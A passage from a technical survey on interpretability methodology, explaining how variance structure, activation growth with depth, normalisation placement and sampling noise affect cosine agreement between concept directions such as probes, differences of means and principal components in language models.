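The proof uses x = 1/λ, which lies between x_min and x_max. The product (x − x_min)(x_max − x) is never negative, so the average of x² is at most (x_min + x_max) times the average of x, minus x_min·x_max. Substituting this bound into the squared cosine and minimising over the average of x gives 4·x_min·x_max / (x_min + x_max)². Its square root is the formula above, since x_max/x_min = k.

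| Variance ratio k | Lowest possible cosine between probe and difference of means |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.60 |
| 42 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

An ordinary concept can produce the lowest cosine. This happens when the concept shifts activations by the same number of standard deviations along the highest-variance and lowest-variance directions, and not at all along the others. For example, if the variances are 1 and 9 (standard deviations of 1 and 3), δ = (1, 3) gives a probe direction of (1, 1/3) and a cosine of 0.6. If δ lies along a single eigenvector, the cosine is 1 whatever k is.

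The probe and the difference of means here come from the same two groups with unlimited data, so a cosine of 0.3 between them shows that they represent different concepts only if the layer's variance ratio is below about 42.

#### Honesty and compassion in two models

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods at every layer of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They had each model write responses under contrasting system prompts, such as one telling it to report a past mistake truthfully and another telling it to deflect. They averaged the activations over each response, then computed a logistic probe and a difference of means. The table gives the mean cosine over all layers.

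| Concept | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Herbster and colleagues attribute the agreement of 0.80 in Qwen to overlap between the honest and dishonest responses, which they say leads the probe to turn away from the difference of means to improve its accuracy. This is plausible but incomplete, because turning only helps when some directions are noisier than others. If the variance were equal in all directions, the ideal probe would match the difference of means however much the groups overlapped. Noise in the probe's weights could also have lowered the agreement.

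The high cosines are more surprising, because a variance ratio of only 4 can lower the cosine to 0.80, and real layers have far larger ratios. The close agreement may be partly due to the penalty on large weights that Herbster and colleagues used in training. Under a very strong penalty, all the weights stay small and every example influences them about equally, so with groups of equal size the probe direction becomes the difference of means. A cosine near 1 can therefore reflect the training settings as well as the model.

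In Qwen, compassion and honesty were tested at the same layers with the same two estimators, but the estimators' agreement was 0.98 for one concept and 0.80 for the other. Agreement between two methods therefore depends on the layer, on where the concept lies relative to the noisy directions, and on the texts.

Henry provides evidence that logistic regression's turn away from the difference of means can be useful. He tested both directions on held-out texts for 17 concepts in six models, measuring the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. In 54 of the 102 combinations, the difference of means reached at least 0.99, and logistic regression added only 0.002. In the 22 where it fell below 0.95, logistic regression added 0.119. For three of the four concepts where the difference of means failed most, logistic regression did as well as usual or better, so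 the information was present but the difference of means captured it poorly.

### Why a principal component turns the other way

A principal component of paired differences responds to variance in the opposite way from a probe. Let d be the difference between the two activations in a pair, with mean δ and covariance C. Without centring, the method looks for the unit vector v along which the differences have the largest average square:

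average of (v · d)² = (variance of d along v) + (v · δ)²

Equivalently, the component is the top eigenvector of C + δδᵀ. If δ is long compared with the variation between pairs, the δδᵀ term dominates and the component points along the difference of means. If the pairs vary more along some other direction, the component turns toward that direction.

Agreement can change abruptly. Suppose the mean difference is (2, 0) and the differences have a variance of 1 along the first axis, so the average square along that axis is 1 + 4 = 5. If the variance along the second axis is 4, the component lies on the first axis and has a cosine of 1 with the difference of means. If that variance is 6, the component lies on the second axis and the cosine is 0. When the mean difference is at an angle to the axes, the change is gradual.

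*EasySteer* (2025) describes a software framework for steering that offers two versions of PCA. Their names can be misleading, because "Center PCA" is the one that reliably keeps the mean difference, δ. It subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, which leaves d/2 and −d/2. These average to zero, so further centring has no effect, and the result is the top eigenvector of C + δδᵀ. "Diff PCA" works on the differences themselves. If the software centres them first, as standard routines do, it removes δ and returns the top eigenvector of C alone.

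We can compare all three methods on the earlier example, which has variances of 1 and 9 and δ = (1, 1). If the members of each pair are otherwise unrelated, their differences have variances of 2 and 18.

| Pair of directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Difference of means (1, 1) and probe (1, 1/9) | 0.78 |
| Difference of means (1, 1) and uncentred principal component (1, 16) | 0.75 |
| Probe and uncentred principal component | 0.17 |

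The probe turns toward the less noisy coordinate and the principal component toward the noisier one, so they are almost at right angles. All three directions come from the same data, without sampling error, and there is only one concept. A researcher reading a table of pairwise cosines like this one could easily conclude that the probe had found a different concept.

Closely matched pairs reduce the problem, because their members share most of their content and the differences vary less. Henry measured this using pairs whose members were small edits of each other. He used the same 17 concepts and six models, at two layers per model, which gave 204 comparisons between a difference of means and an uncentred principal component.

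| Cosine between the two directions | Comparisons | Average loss in detection from using the principal component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 111 | 0.003 |
| From 0.90 to 0.99 | 67 | 0.025 |
| Below 0.90 | 26 | 0.139 |

The median cosine was 0.992 at one of the two layers and 0.993 at the other, so the methods are usually interchangeable on such pairs. The exceptions were 13 per cent of cases, in which the principal component was much worse at detecting the concept. The average loss did not shrink as Henry increased the training set from 10 pairs to 200. More data would have reduced an error caused by noise, so this suggests that the two methods estimate different things.

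The principal component depends on the largest variance along any one direction, not on the total variance. Henry reports that paired differences in Gemma-2 models have an effective dimension of 20 to 78, compared with 3 to 14 in other families. For the same total variance, a single direction is therefore less likely to outweigh the mean difference in Gemma-2. This remains a prediction, because his six models didn't include a Gemma-2 model.

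### One coordinate with most of the variance

In some widely used models, variance is far more uneven than in these examples. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, studied directions for refusal and moral concepts and kept getting results that further checks overturned, partly because a few coordinates were dominant. In Qwen2.5-7B, coordinate 458 held 59 per cent of the variance in the residual stream, and in Llama-3.1-8B, coordinate 788 held 32 per cent. The largest share in OLMo-3-7B was 1.4 per cent.

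To find the chance baseline, Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same covariance as the activations and computed their cosines. The last column below gives the 95th percentile of the absolute cosines.

| Model | Share of largest coordinate | Effective dimension | After standardisation | 95th percentile of chance cosines, before standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4 per cent | 43 | 94 | 0.26 |
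| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 per cent | 1.5 | 89 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59 per cent | 1.0 | 39 | 0.995 |

A cosine of 0.3 just passes this test in OLMo, but almost nothing could pass it in Qwen. Even the difference-of-means directions for "ethics" and "morality", which had a cosine of 0.90 in Qwen, were below the chance threshold. Reblitz-Richardson calls such a baseline saturated because it is so close to its maximum that the test can no longer distinguish agreement from chance.

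The saturated baseline is calculated correctly. If two directions lie almost entirely along one axis, their cosine depends mostly on whether they point the same way along it. However, the baseline is only appropriate if concept directions vary as the activations do, and they may not. Directions from well-matched texts can have little component along a dominant coordinate if its value is similar in both groups of texts. Reblitz-Richardson reports that a set of moral directions from a base model (one without instruction training) did not collapse onto the dominant coordinate. The baseline would be much too strict for such directions.

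Coordinate 458's 59 per cent share of the variance does not by itself explain an effective dimension of 1.0. That share limits the effective dimension to at most 1/0.59², or about 2.9, but a value of 1.0 requires nearly all the variance to lie along a single direction. Either other coordinates vary together with coordinate 458, or the two figures come from different samples of activations.

#### Effects on agreement between methods

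A dominant coordinate can also lower the agreement between two methods that estimate a direction for the same concept. The ideal probe gives almost no weight to a coordinate with so much variance, but the difference of means still includes it. If that coordinate accounts for a share a of δ's squared length, and the other coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variances, the cosine between the probe and the difference of means is about √(1 − a).

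If a concept shifts every coordinate by the same number of standard deviations, the share a equals the coordinate's share of the variance. With the shares measured above, the cosine would then be 0.99 in OLMo, 0.82 in Llama and 0.64 in Qwen. Real coordinates are correlated and differ in variance, so these values are not predictions for the three models. They show that one coordinate could lower agreement by a third with no change in how well the model represents the concept.

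A dominant coordinate can make the cosine between two differences of means misleadingly high or low. For example, (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.92, although they have nothing in common outside the first coordinate. The cosine of (10, 3, 0) and (−10, 3, 0) is −0.83, although they share the same shift in the second coordinate, because their first coordinates have opposite signs, perhaps because of noise.

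### Different tokens in the same layer

Effective dimension depends on which tokens a researcher records, even within one layer. Reblitz-Richardson compared the text of a request with the control token at the end of the prompt, where researchers often extract refusal directions. The values come from 240 texts per model.

| Model | End-of-prompt token | Same token, standardised | Last token of the request | Average over the request |
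|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3 | 14.2 | 97.3 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 13.5 | 42.4 | 32.7 |

The effective dimension is four to nine times smaller at the end of the prompt than at the last token of the request. In Llama, the standard deviation of cosines expected by chance rises from about 0.10 to 0.31, so a cosine of 0.3 would be three standard deviations from zero at the last token of the request but only about one at the end of the prompt.

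Reblitz-Richardson used the end-of-prompt token to compare the direction for refusing with the direction for judging a request immoral. The absolute cosines were 0.10 in OLMo, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama, and the 95th percentiles expected by chance were 0.41, 0.42 and 0.51. Qwen's 0.32 is therefore no evidence of a relation, although it would have looked overwhelming by the simple 1/√d baseline. Reblitz-Richardson also interprets the low values as active separation between the two directions. That doesn't follow, because unrelated directions often have small cosines too. With a spread of 0.26, about three in ten would have absolute cosines below 0.10.

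The request tokens of Llama and Qwen have effective dimensions between 27 and 97 here, compared with 1.5 and 1.0 in the previous table, so the collapse is not a fixed property of these models. It may come from including sink tokens, which receive much of the attention and often have extreme values in the dominant coordinates. The sink token is usually the first token of a text. Reblitz-Richardson recommends excluding sink tokens when estimating standard deviations.

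The number of texts also affects the measured effective dimension, because n samples can show at most n − 1 dimensions. For roughly Gaussian activations, 1 / measured ≈ 1 / true + 1 / n. With 240 texts, a measured value of 97 corresponds to a true value of about 160, while a measured value of 10 is close to the true value. Effective dimensions from studies with different sample sizes are therefore comparable only when they are small relative to both sample sizes.

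### Standardisation and its limits

The common fix is standardisation, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation so that none dominates because of its scale. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought cosines between words closer to human judgements of similarity and removed much of the apparent decline in late layers. In the three models above, standardisation raised the effective dimension from 1.0, 1.5 and 43 to 39, 89 and 94. The chance spread is then about 0.16 in Qwen and 0.1 in Llama and OLMo, so a cosine of 0.3 is more comparable across the three.

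Standardisation also changes the agreement between methods, and the result depends on whether one converts both directions. In the example with variances of 1 and 9, dividing δ = (1, 1) by the standard deviations gives (1, 1/3), which matches the weights of a probe trained on the standardised data.

| What one compares | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Both directions in the original coordinates | 0.78 |
| Difference of means in the original coordinates, probe weights in standardised ones | 0.89 |
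| Both directions in standardised coordinates | 1.00 |

The value 0.89 is wrong because it mixes two coordinate systems. The other two values are correct. Standardisation removes the whole disagreement here because the coordinates are uncorrelated. If they were correlated, the probe and the difference of means would still point in different directions after standardisation.

Correlation also explains why standardisation does so little at the end-of-prompt token, where it raises Qwen's effective dimension only from 8.6 to 13.5. Thousands of coordinates vary together in a few patterns at this token, and rescaling each coordinate separately doesn't change that. In OLMo, the largest coordinate there holds just 0.2 per cent of the variance, so standardisation has no dominant coordinate to shrink. Reblitz-Richardson shuffled each coordinate's values independently across texts, which keeps every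 variance but destroys the correlations. The original effective dimensions were only 4 to 8 per cent of the shuffled ones.

Reblitz-Richardson also raises a more basic objection, that standardisation can erase real structure. After dividing the dominant coordinate by 10, the vectors (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 3) become (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and their cosine drops from 0.92 to 0.1. If the shared shift along that coordinate came from an irrelevant difference between the texts, such as punctuation, 0.1 is the better summary. But if the model uses that coordinate to represent both concepts, standardisation has hidden most of their agreement.

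The evidence on whether models use dominant coordinates is mixed. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most influenced the predictions. But Reblitz-Richardson cites other work in which removing a small set of such coordinates disrupted the model. A coordinate can also be important to a model in general but unrelated to a particular concept.

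An alternative to standardisation is to remove the dominant coordinates, for example every coordinate with more than 5 per cent of the variance. Reblitz-Richardson used both methods to test how much of the refusal direction lies in the space spanned by the moral directions. With standardisation, the refusal direction scored 0.20 and the control directions 0.10. With removal, it scored 0.21 and the controls 0.45 to 0.55. The choice of method therefore changed whether refusal was more or less closely related to the moral directions than the controls were.

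When the two repairs disagree like this, Reblitz-Richardson recommends extracting the directions again from a different token or text format, instead of choosing between the baselines. It also helps to run the same analysis on a model without dominant coordinates, such as OLMo, where the conclusion should be the same with and without standardisation.

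## Does the growth of activations with depth change a cosine?

Activations usually get longer from layer to layer, often several times over. Growth alone does not change the cosine between two difference-of-means directions. If every activation in a layer is s times as long, both group means are too, and so is their difference:

sμ₁ − sμ₀ = s(μ₁ − μ₀)

Multiplying all of a layer's activations by a positive constant s doesn't change the cosine between two directions, because a cosine doesn't depend on length. Principal components also keep their directions. The textbook probe direction, Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), becomes s times shorter, because the covariance grows by s² and the difference in means by s, but it points the same way. The chance baseline stays the same too, because the effective dimension is a ratio in which s cancels.

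Growth can still change an agreement score indirectly, through settings that a researcher keeps fixed while the activations grow.

### Why activations grow

Most current language models normalise activations only where a block reads them. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write one layer of such a model as two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

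h″ = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

Norm rescales a copy of the vector to a standard length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Nothing rescales h itself, so the blocks' outputs accumulate.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) works out the simplest case, in which every update has length 1 and an independent direction. The updates are then at right angles on average, so their squared lengths add up and the stream has a length of about √L after L updates. A model with 32 layers makes 64 updates, so its stream reaches a length of about 8. Updates that point partly along the stream make it grow faster. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) points out that only updates that consistently point against the stream could prevent growth.

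Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner observed faster growth in GPT-2 XL in 2023. The stream grew exponentially, by about 4.5 per cent per layer over most of the network, which makes it nearly five times as long after 36 layers. Later blocks must write longer updates to sustain this growth. An update at right angles to the stream has to be 30 per cent as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5 per cent.

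The learned gains may make this possible. Training usually penalises large weights, so Franke and colleagues suggest that the longer outputs come from the gains instead. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) did find that gains increase with depth across 16 language models from nine families, most clearly in the feed-forward blocks.

Activations grow by very different amounts in different models. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers they analysed. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found that the root mean square of the activations' coordinates in OLMo-2 1B rose roughly eightfold, from about 0.13 in early layers to about 1.0 in late ones.

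In a real model, activations grow because layers add updates to the residual stream, and these additions can also turn a concept direction. The difference of means after a layer equals the difference before it plus the difference between the two groups' average updates. Suppose the stream has a length of 100, the difference of means is (1, 0), and the groups' average updates differ by (0, 1). The new difference of means is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the old one, although an update of length 1 turns the stream by less than a degree.

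In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the updates became much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of the network and stayed small until the last few layers. Even these small updates can turn a concept direction a long way, because the difference of means is usually much shorter than the activations. If agreement between two methods changes for this reason, the change is real and no rescaling should remove it.

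### A fixed penalty has less effect on longer activations

Logistic probes are different, because most researchers train them with a penalty on large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a typical objective, which the paper minimises over the weights w and the offset b:

average prediction loss for w · h + b, plus λ‖w‖²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. What follows is a derivation, not an experimental result. Multiply all the activations by s, and define u = sw. The score w · (sh) + b is then equal to u · h + b, and ‖w‖² is equal to ‖u‖²/s², so the objective becomes

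average prediction loss for u · h + b, plus (λ/s²)‖u‖²

This is the objective for the original activations with a penalty of λ/s². Since u and w point the same way, making activations s times longer has the same effect on the probe direction as dividing the penalty by s².

The strength of the penalty matters because a very strong one gives the direction of the difference of means, even for groups of unequal size, as long as the penalty excludes the offset. The probe then predicts a probability close to π, the share of texts with the concept, for every text. Its weights are roughly proportional to the average of (label − π)h, with labels of 1 and 0, which equals π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀).

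With a very weak penalty, the probe instead gives the widest-margin direction, or the ordinary logistic fit if the groups overlap. Agreement between the probe and the difference of means can therefore fall with depth simply because the activations get longer.

To see how large the effect could be, we can use Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions, (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within the groups and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the difference of means and a small one gives the textbook probe. The same rule holds for this family. Multiplying the activations by s has the same effect on the direction as dividing λ by s², because s²Σ + λI = s²(Σ + (λ/s²)I).

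The table shows the cosine between this direction and the difference of means in two examples. λ is 10 throughout, and only the length of the activations changes.

| Growth s | Effective penalty | Variances 1 and 9, δ = (1, 1) | Variances 1 and 100, δ = (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

In the last column, the cosine falls from 0.77 to 0.26 when length increases fourfold. The concept, the shape of the data and the estimator's settings are the same in every row.

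Activations in Qwen3-8B-Base grow 4.4 times with depth, which divides the effective penalty by 19. The divisor is only 2.3 for Gemma-2-2B and about 60 for OLMo-2 1B. Variance can differ far more between models than between layers of one model. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-group variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A penalty of 1 is 100 times the average variance in the Llama model, which puts the direction near the difference of means. In the Gemma model, the same penalty is less than a thousandth of the average variance and has almost no effect on most directions. Sadeghi and Becker therefore set λ to a multiple of each model's average variance.

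Standardising the activations also avoids the problem. Bajwa and Poesio use a fixed penalty of 10, but they first scale every coordinate to a variance of 1, so the growth of activations with depth cannot affect their probes.

#### Has anyone tested this?

A good test would be to train probes on one layer with many penalties and report each probe's cosine with the difference of means. By the derivation, changing the penalty by a factor of 10,000 is equivalent to changing the activations' length by a factor of 100.

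*Detection Without Correction* (2026) varied the penalty by that much for a probe that detects hallucinations. The area under the curve, a measure of how well the probe ranks texts, changed by at most 0.8 per cent. The paper concludes that the hallucination direction is robust, but it measured only detection. When a concept is easy to detect, probes that point in quite different directions can score almost equally well. Sadeghi and Becker vary the direction itself, but they compute it by formula and note that their results do not cover trained probes. The drift with depth therefore follows mathematically from fixing the penalty, but its size in trained probes remains uncertain.

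Choosing the penalty separately for each layer is a partial remedy. *RAPTOR* (2026) standardises the activations and then selects the penalty on held-out data for each combination of model, layer and concept. This should work well when held-out performance has a clear peak. If performance is nearly flat, as in the hallucination study, chance variation in the held-out data determines which penalty is selected, and the probe's cosine with other directions will depend on that variation. Reporting the cosine at several penalties would help.

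Even without the penalty, a probe's direction can still depend on the length of the activations, because researchers often stop training after a fixed number of steps. Substituting u = sw shows that making the activations s times longer multiplies the effective learning rate by s² with ordinary gradient descent. With Adam, whose step size barely depends on the size of the gradient, the factor is about s. Probes in later layers, where activations are longer, therefore get closer to their final direction in the same number of steps.

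Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Dhor and Chen give the standard objective as the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents' activations. If the inputs are s times longer and the decoder vectors keep their length, the error grows by a factor of s² but the penalty only by a factor of s. This has the same effect as dividing λ by s, so an autoencoder trained with the same λ on a later layer will tend to use more latents per token. The latent that best matches a concept could change as a result.

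### Pooling layers

Some researchers combine layers before computing a cosine, for example by joining the directions from several layers end to end into one vector. The directions with the largest norms then dominate the cosine.

Suppose the directions from two methods have a cosine of 0.8 in an early layer, where both have length 1, and 0.1 in a late layer, where both have length 10. If we join each method's two directions into one vector, the dot product of the joined vectors is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.8, and each has a squared length of 1 + 100 = 101. The pooled cosine is therefore 10.8/101, or 0.11, although the average of the two layers' cosines is 0.45. If the lengths were reversed, the pooled cosine would be 0.79.

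Pooling directions across layers can make two methods that agree perfectly appear to disagree. Suppose the late layer is an exact copy of the early one with activations ten times as long, and that the probe and the difference of means point the same way in both. The difference of means is then ten times longer in the late layer, while the probe's weights are ten times shorter, because smaller weights on longer activations give the same score. If the lengths in the early and late layers are 1 and 10 for the difference of means and 1 and 0.1 for the probe, the dot product is 2 and the pooled cosine is 0.20. Scaling each layer's direction to length one before joining them gives the correct value of 1.

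The growth of activations with depth also affects a single probe trained on several layers at once. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* considers joining a token's activations from all layers into one input for a penalised probe. A layer with activations four times as long needs weights only a quarter as large to contribute the same amount to the score, and those weights incur a sixteenth of the penalty. The probe will therefore rely more on late layers than their information warrants. Tuning the penalty, as the paper does, changes its overall strength but not this imbalance between layers.

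Layers also differ in how their activations change, which is another reason besides length to keep them separate. Dhor and Chen fitted linear models to predict the next layer's activations, using either one model per layer or one for all layers. In GPT-2 small, the relative error was 0.26 for the separate fits and 0.43 for the pooled fit. The gap was smaller in Gemma-2-2B (0.33 and 0.42) and Qwen3-8B-Base (0.24 and 0.29). These fits describe how activations change between layers, not concept directions, but they suggest that an average over layers may not describe any single layer well.

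### Perturbations of a fixed size

Researchers also compare layers by disturbing the activations and measuring the effect. If the disturbance has the same size in every layer, it is proportionally smaller where activations are longer.

Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-2 1B shows how misleading this can be. He trained probes to distinguish morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". He then added random noise to the test activations and recorded the lowest noise level at which a probe's accuracy fell below 60 per cent. A low level means the representation is fragile. He repeated this at 37 points early in the model's training.

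Late layers seemed much more robust to noise than early ones, largely because their activations are larger. They tolerated 7 times as much noise at the last of these points and almost 15 times as much at an earlier one, but a noise level of 1 is nearly eight times the typical size of a coordinate in the early layers and about equal to it in the late ones. In a corrected version of the paper, Reblitz-Richardson scaled every layer to a root mean square of 1 and retrained the probes. The ratio dropped to about 2, and in 8 of the 37 cases robustness no longer increased steadily from early to middle to late layers.

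He does not claim that the remaining factor of 2 is real, because the scaling equalises size but not how the variance is distributed over directions. The measurement is also coarse, as neighbouring noise levels differ by a factor of about three. (His later paper on calibrating instruments describes the original result as showing late layers to be "far more fragile", which has the direction backwards.)

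The correction also removed a decline over training. In the original units, the average noise tolerance fell from 18.3 to 4.7 after the probes' accuracy had levelled off. After scaling, it rose from 13.8 to 15.0. So activation size can confound comparisons between training checkpoints as well as between layers.

Comparing the same layer in different models is safer, but activation sizes can still differ. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of the model on different texts, and the copy trained on repeated moral statements had activations about 10 per cent smaller than the others. It tolerated 29 per cent less noise than a copy trained on fables, and 22 per cent less after scaling. Reblitz-Richardson reports that scaling removed about two-thirds of the gap, but this compares gaps in different units. In relative terms, scaling removed about a quarter.

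The growth of activations also affects steering. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 10 turns the stream by 5.7 degrees, but adding it to a stream of length 44 turns it by only 1.3 degrees. Two directions may seem to have similar effects in a late layer because neither was strong enough to do much. Sadeghi and Becker avoid this by scaling the added vector in proportion to the length of each activation.

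### Where the model normalises

The activations a researcher reads from the residual stream also depend on where the model normalises. Llama and Qwen models use the common pre-norm arrangement, in which each block reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its raw output back. In OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, each block reads the stream without normalisation, and the model normalises the block's output before adding it. This limits the length of each update but not of their sum, which is why activations in OLMo-2 1B still grow eightfold.

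A third arrangement normalises the stream itself after each addition, so its length stays bounded, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs* (2026) notes. Papers call both this design and OLMo's "post-norm", so we can't tell from the name alone whether activations grow.

These differences need correcting only when a direction is computed from a block's output rather than from the stream, because OLMo normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream. Reblitz-Richardson summed the contributions of the embedding and all the blocks to the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B. The total was 3.05 times the actual value in the stream with raw outputs, and 0.9999 times with the normalisation included. In Llama and Qwen, the raw outputs add up correctly.

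Even within the residual stream, one can record the vector before or after the next block's normalisation. This choice can change the direction of a difference of means, because normalisation divides each token's activation by a different number. For example, suppose a concept shifts one text's activation by (1, 0) and another's by (0, 1), and the activations have lengths of about 100 and 10. The average shift is (0.5, 0.5) before normalisation and proportional to (1, 10) after it, and the cosine between these directions is 0.77. The learned gains can change the direction further by scaling some coordinates more than others.

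*Representation of syntax in LLMs* compared GPT-2's activations before and after normalisation, using probes that reconstruct the grammatical structure of sentences. The best probes recovered 77.6 per cent of the links between words from activations before normalisation and 77.4 per cent from those after it. The difference exceeded 1.5 percentage points only in the deepest layers, where the residual stream grows sharply. The same information seems to be available either way, but this is weak evidence about whether the directions agree.

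#### Designs that limit or increase growth

Several recent designs deliberately change the length of the stream. Their developers tested training and performance but not concept directions, so the effects on cosines described below are inferences from the designs.

nGPT, an earlier design that Franke and colleagues build on, rescales the stream to length 1 after every update. Their anGPT approximates this with constant factors, which greatly reduces growth but does not eliminate it. A fixed penalty is then more comparable between layers, but not fully. The probe's offset absorbs the mean activation, so the penalty's effect depends on the variance around that mean. For activations of length 1, variance makes up 20 per cent of the squared length if their average cosine with each other is 0.8, and 80 per cent if it is 0.2. The same penalty is therefore four times as strong, relative to the variance,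 when the average cosine is 0.8.

Figliolia and Millidge store the stream's length separately from its direction, so each block can turn the stream by a similar amount at any depth. In their experiments, the stream in standard models became up to 120 times as long as in this design. A researcher studying a model with this design has to decide whether to multiply the stream's direction by the stored length before averaging over texts. The two choices can give different concept directions, as in the example above.

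Srivastava and Kanan take the opposite approach with LayerRoPE, which reduces what each block reads and amplifies what it writes. At 1.3 billion parameters, the variance of the stream was 4 to 100 times as large as in the same model without LayerRoPE. If that increase is uniform across directions, it weakens a fixed probe penalty by the same factor. Agreement between a probe and a difference of means could then be quite different in two models with nearly identical architectures.

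Srivastava and Kanan describe another design, Hyper-Connections, which replaces the single residual stream with several parallel streams and mixes them between layers. A given layer therefore has no single residual vector. One can compute an agreement score in each stream, or join the streams, in which case the stream with the largest norm will dominate the score. Neither score is directly comparable with one from an ordinary transformer unless the researcher says how the streams were combined.

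## How much of the disagreement is sampling noise?

Researchers estimate every concept direction from a limited number of texts, and different texts would have given a different estimate. Two estimates of the same direction from separate data therefore have a cosine below 1, even when the method and layer are the same. Their expected cosine is the reliability ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.4 in one model and 0.99 in another, an agreement score of 0.3 is close to the ceiling in the first model and far below it in the second.

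### The expected cosine between two halves

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) derives the ceiling for differences of means. Suppose n texts have the concept and n do not. The activations in each group vary independently in all d coordinates, with standard deviation σ, and the true difference between the group means is δ. Each group is then split into random halves, and each half of the data gives one difference of means.

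Each mean averages n/2 texts, so its error has a variance of 2σ²/n in every coordinate. Subtracting one mean from the other doubles the variance to 4σ²/n. The two estimates are δ + e₁ and δ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent errors that average zero.

The errors cancel on average in the dot product, which leaves ‖δ‖². They don't cancel in the lengths, because squared errors in all d coordinates add up. Each estimate has an average squared length of ‖δ‖² + 4dσ²/n, so

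expected cosine ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 4dσ²/n)

Varshney writes the separation between the groups as ρ = ‖δ‖/σ, in units of the noise in one coordinate, and defines κ = nρ²/d. The formula then becomes

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ)

A κ of 4 gives a cosine of 0.5, and a κ of 100 gives 0.96. Doubling the number of texts doubles κ, and doubling the separation quadruples it. (Varshney calls the result a noise floor, but for agreement between two directions it acts as a ceiling.)

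Like the formula for chance cosines, this one replaces the vectors' lengths with their averages. In Varshney's simulations of eleven settings, with κ from 0.77 to 627, it predicted the average cosine over many data sets to within 0.0015. With κ near 1, the cosine from a single data set had a standard deviation of 0.014 in 4,096 dimensions but 0.12 in 64. Many layers have effective dimensions closer to 64 than to 4,096, so a cosine from one random split can be far from the average.

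If the coordinates have different variances, the sum of those variances replaces dσ², so the ceiling depends on the total variance and very little on how it is spread across coordinates. A coordinate with very high variance can still lower the ceiling by raising the total. In Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate held 59 per cent of the variance. If a concept doesn't shift that coordinate, removing it would multiply κ by 2.4, and a ceiling of 0.50 would rise to 0.71.

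### Six layers of one model

Varshney measured the separation in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has a width of 1,536, using 256 harmful requests and 256 harmless instructions.

| Layer | Separation ρ | κ | Ceiling from the formula | Measured ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.3 | 196 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| 8 | 33.5 | 188 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| 12 | 32.9 | 180 | 0.978 | 0.979 |
| 16 | 61.3 | 627 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
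| 20 | 59.0 | 581 | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| 24 | 56.1 | 525 | 0.992 | 0.993 |

Sampling noise is a minor issue here. But the two sets of prompts come from different collections and probably differ in style as well as harmfulness, so subtler concepts are likely to have smaller separations.

The ceilings look similar across layers only because each group has 256 texts, even though κ more than triples between layers 12 and 16. With only 8 texts per group, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.58 at layer 12 and 0.83 at layer 16. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for a change in how the model represents the concept.

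Calculating κ from data requires correcting the estimated separation first, because noise also lengthens the difference of means. Varshney simulated 256 texts per group in 2,048 dimensions. When the true ρ was 0.5, the uncorrected estimate averaged 4.03, which would imply a ceiling of 0.34 when the true ceiling is below 0.01. Subtracting the expected noise, 2dσ²/n, from the squared length reduced the estimate to 0.44. Splitting the data and measuring the cosine directly is simpler because it doesn't require an estimate of ρ.

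#### Carrying the separation to a wider model

Varshney also wanted to judge a published cosine of 0.996 between refusal directions in Llama-2-7B before and after quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Llama-2-7B has a width of 4,096, and Varshney notes that the original study did not report how many prompts were used to compute the cosine. The table shows two ways to apply the layer-16 measurement from Qwen.

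| Texts per group | Ceiling if ρ stays at 61.3 | Ceiling if the separation per coordinate stays the same (ρ = 100.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.984 |
| 256 | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| 512 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| 1,024 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

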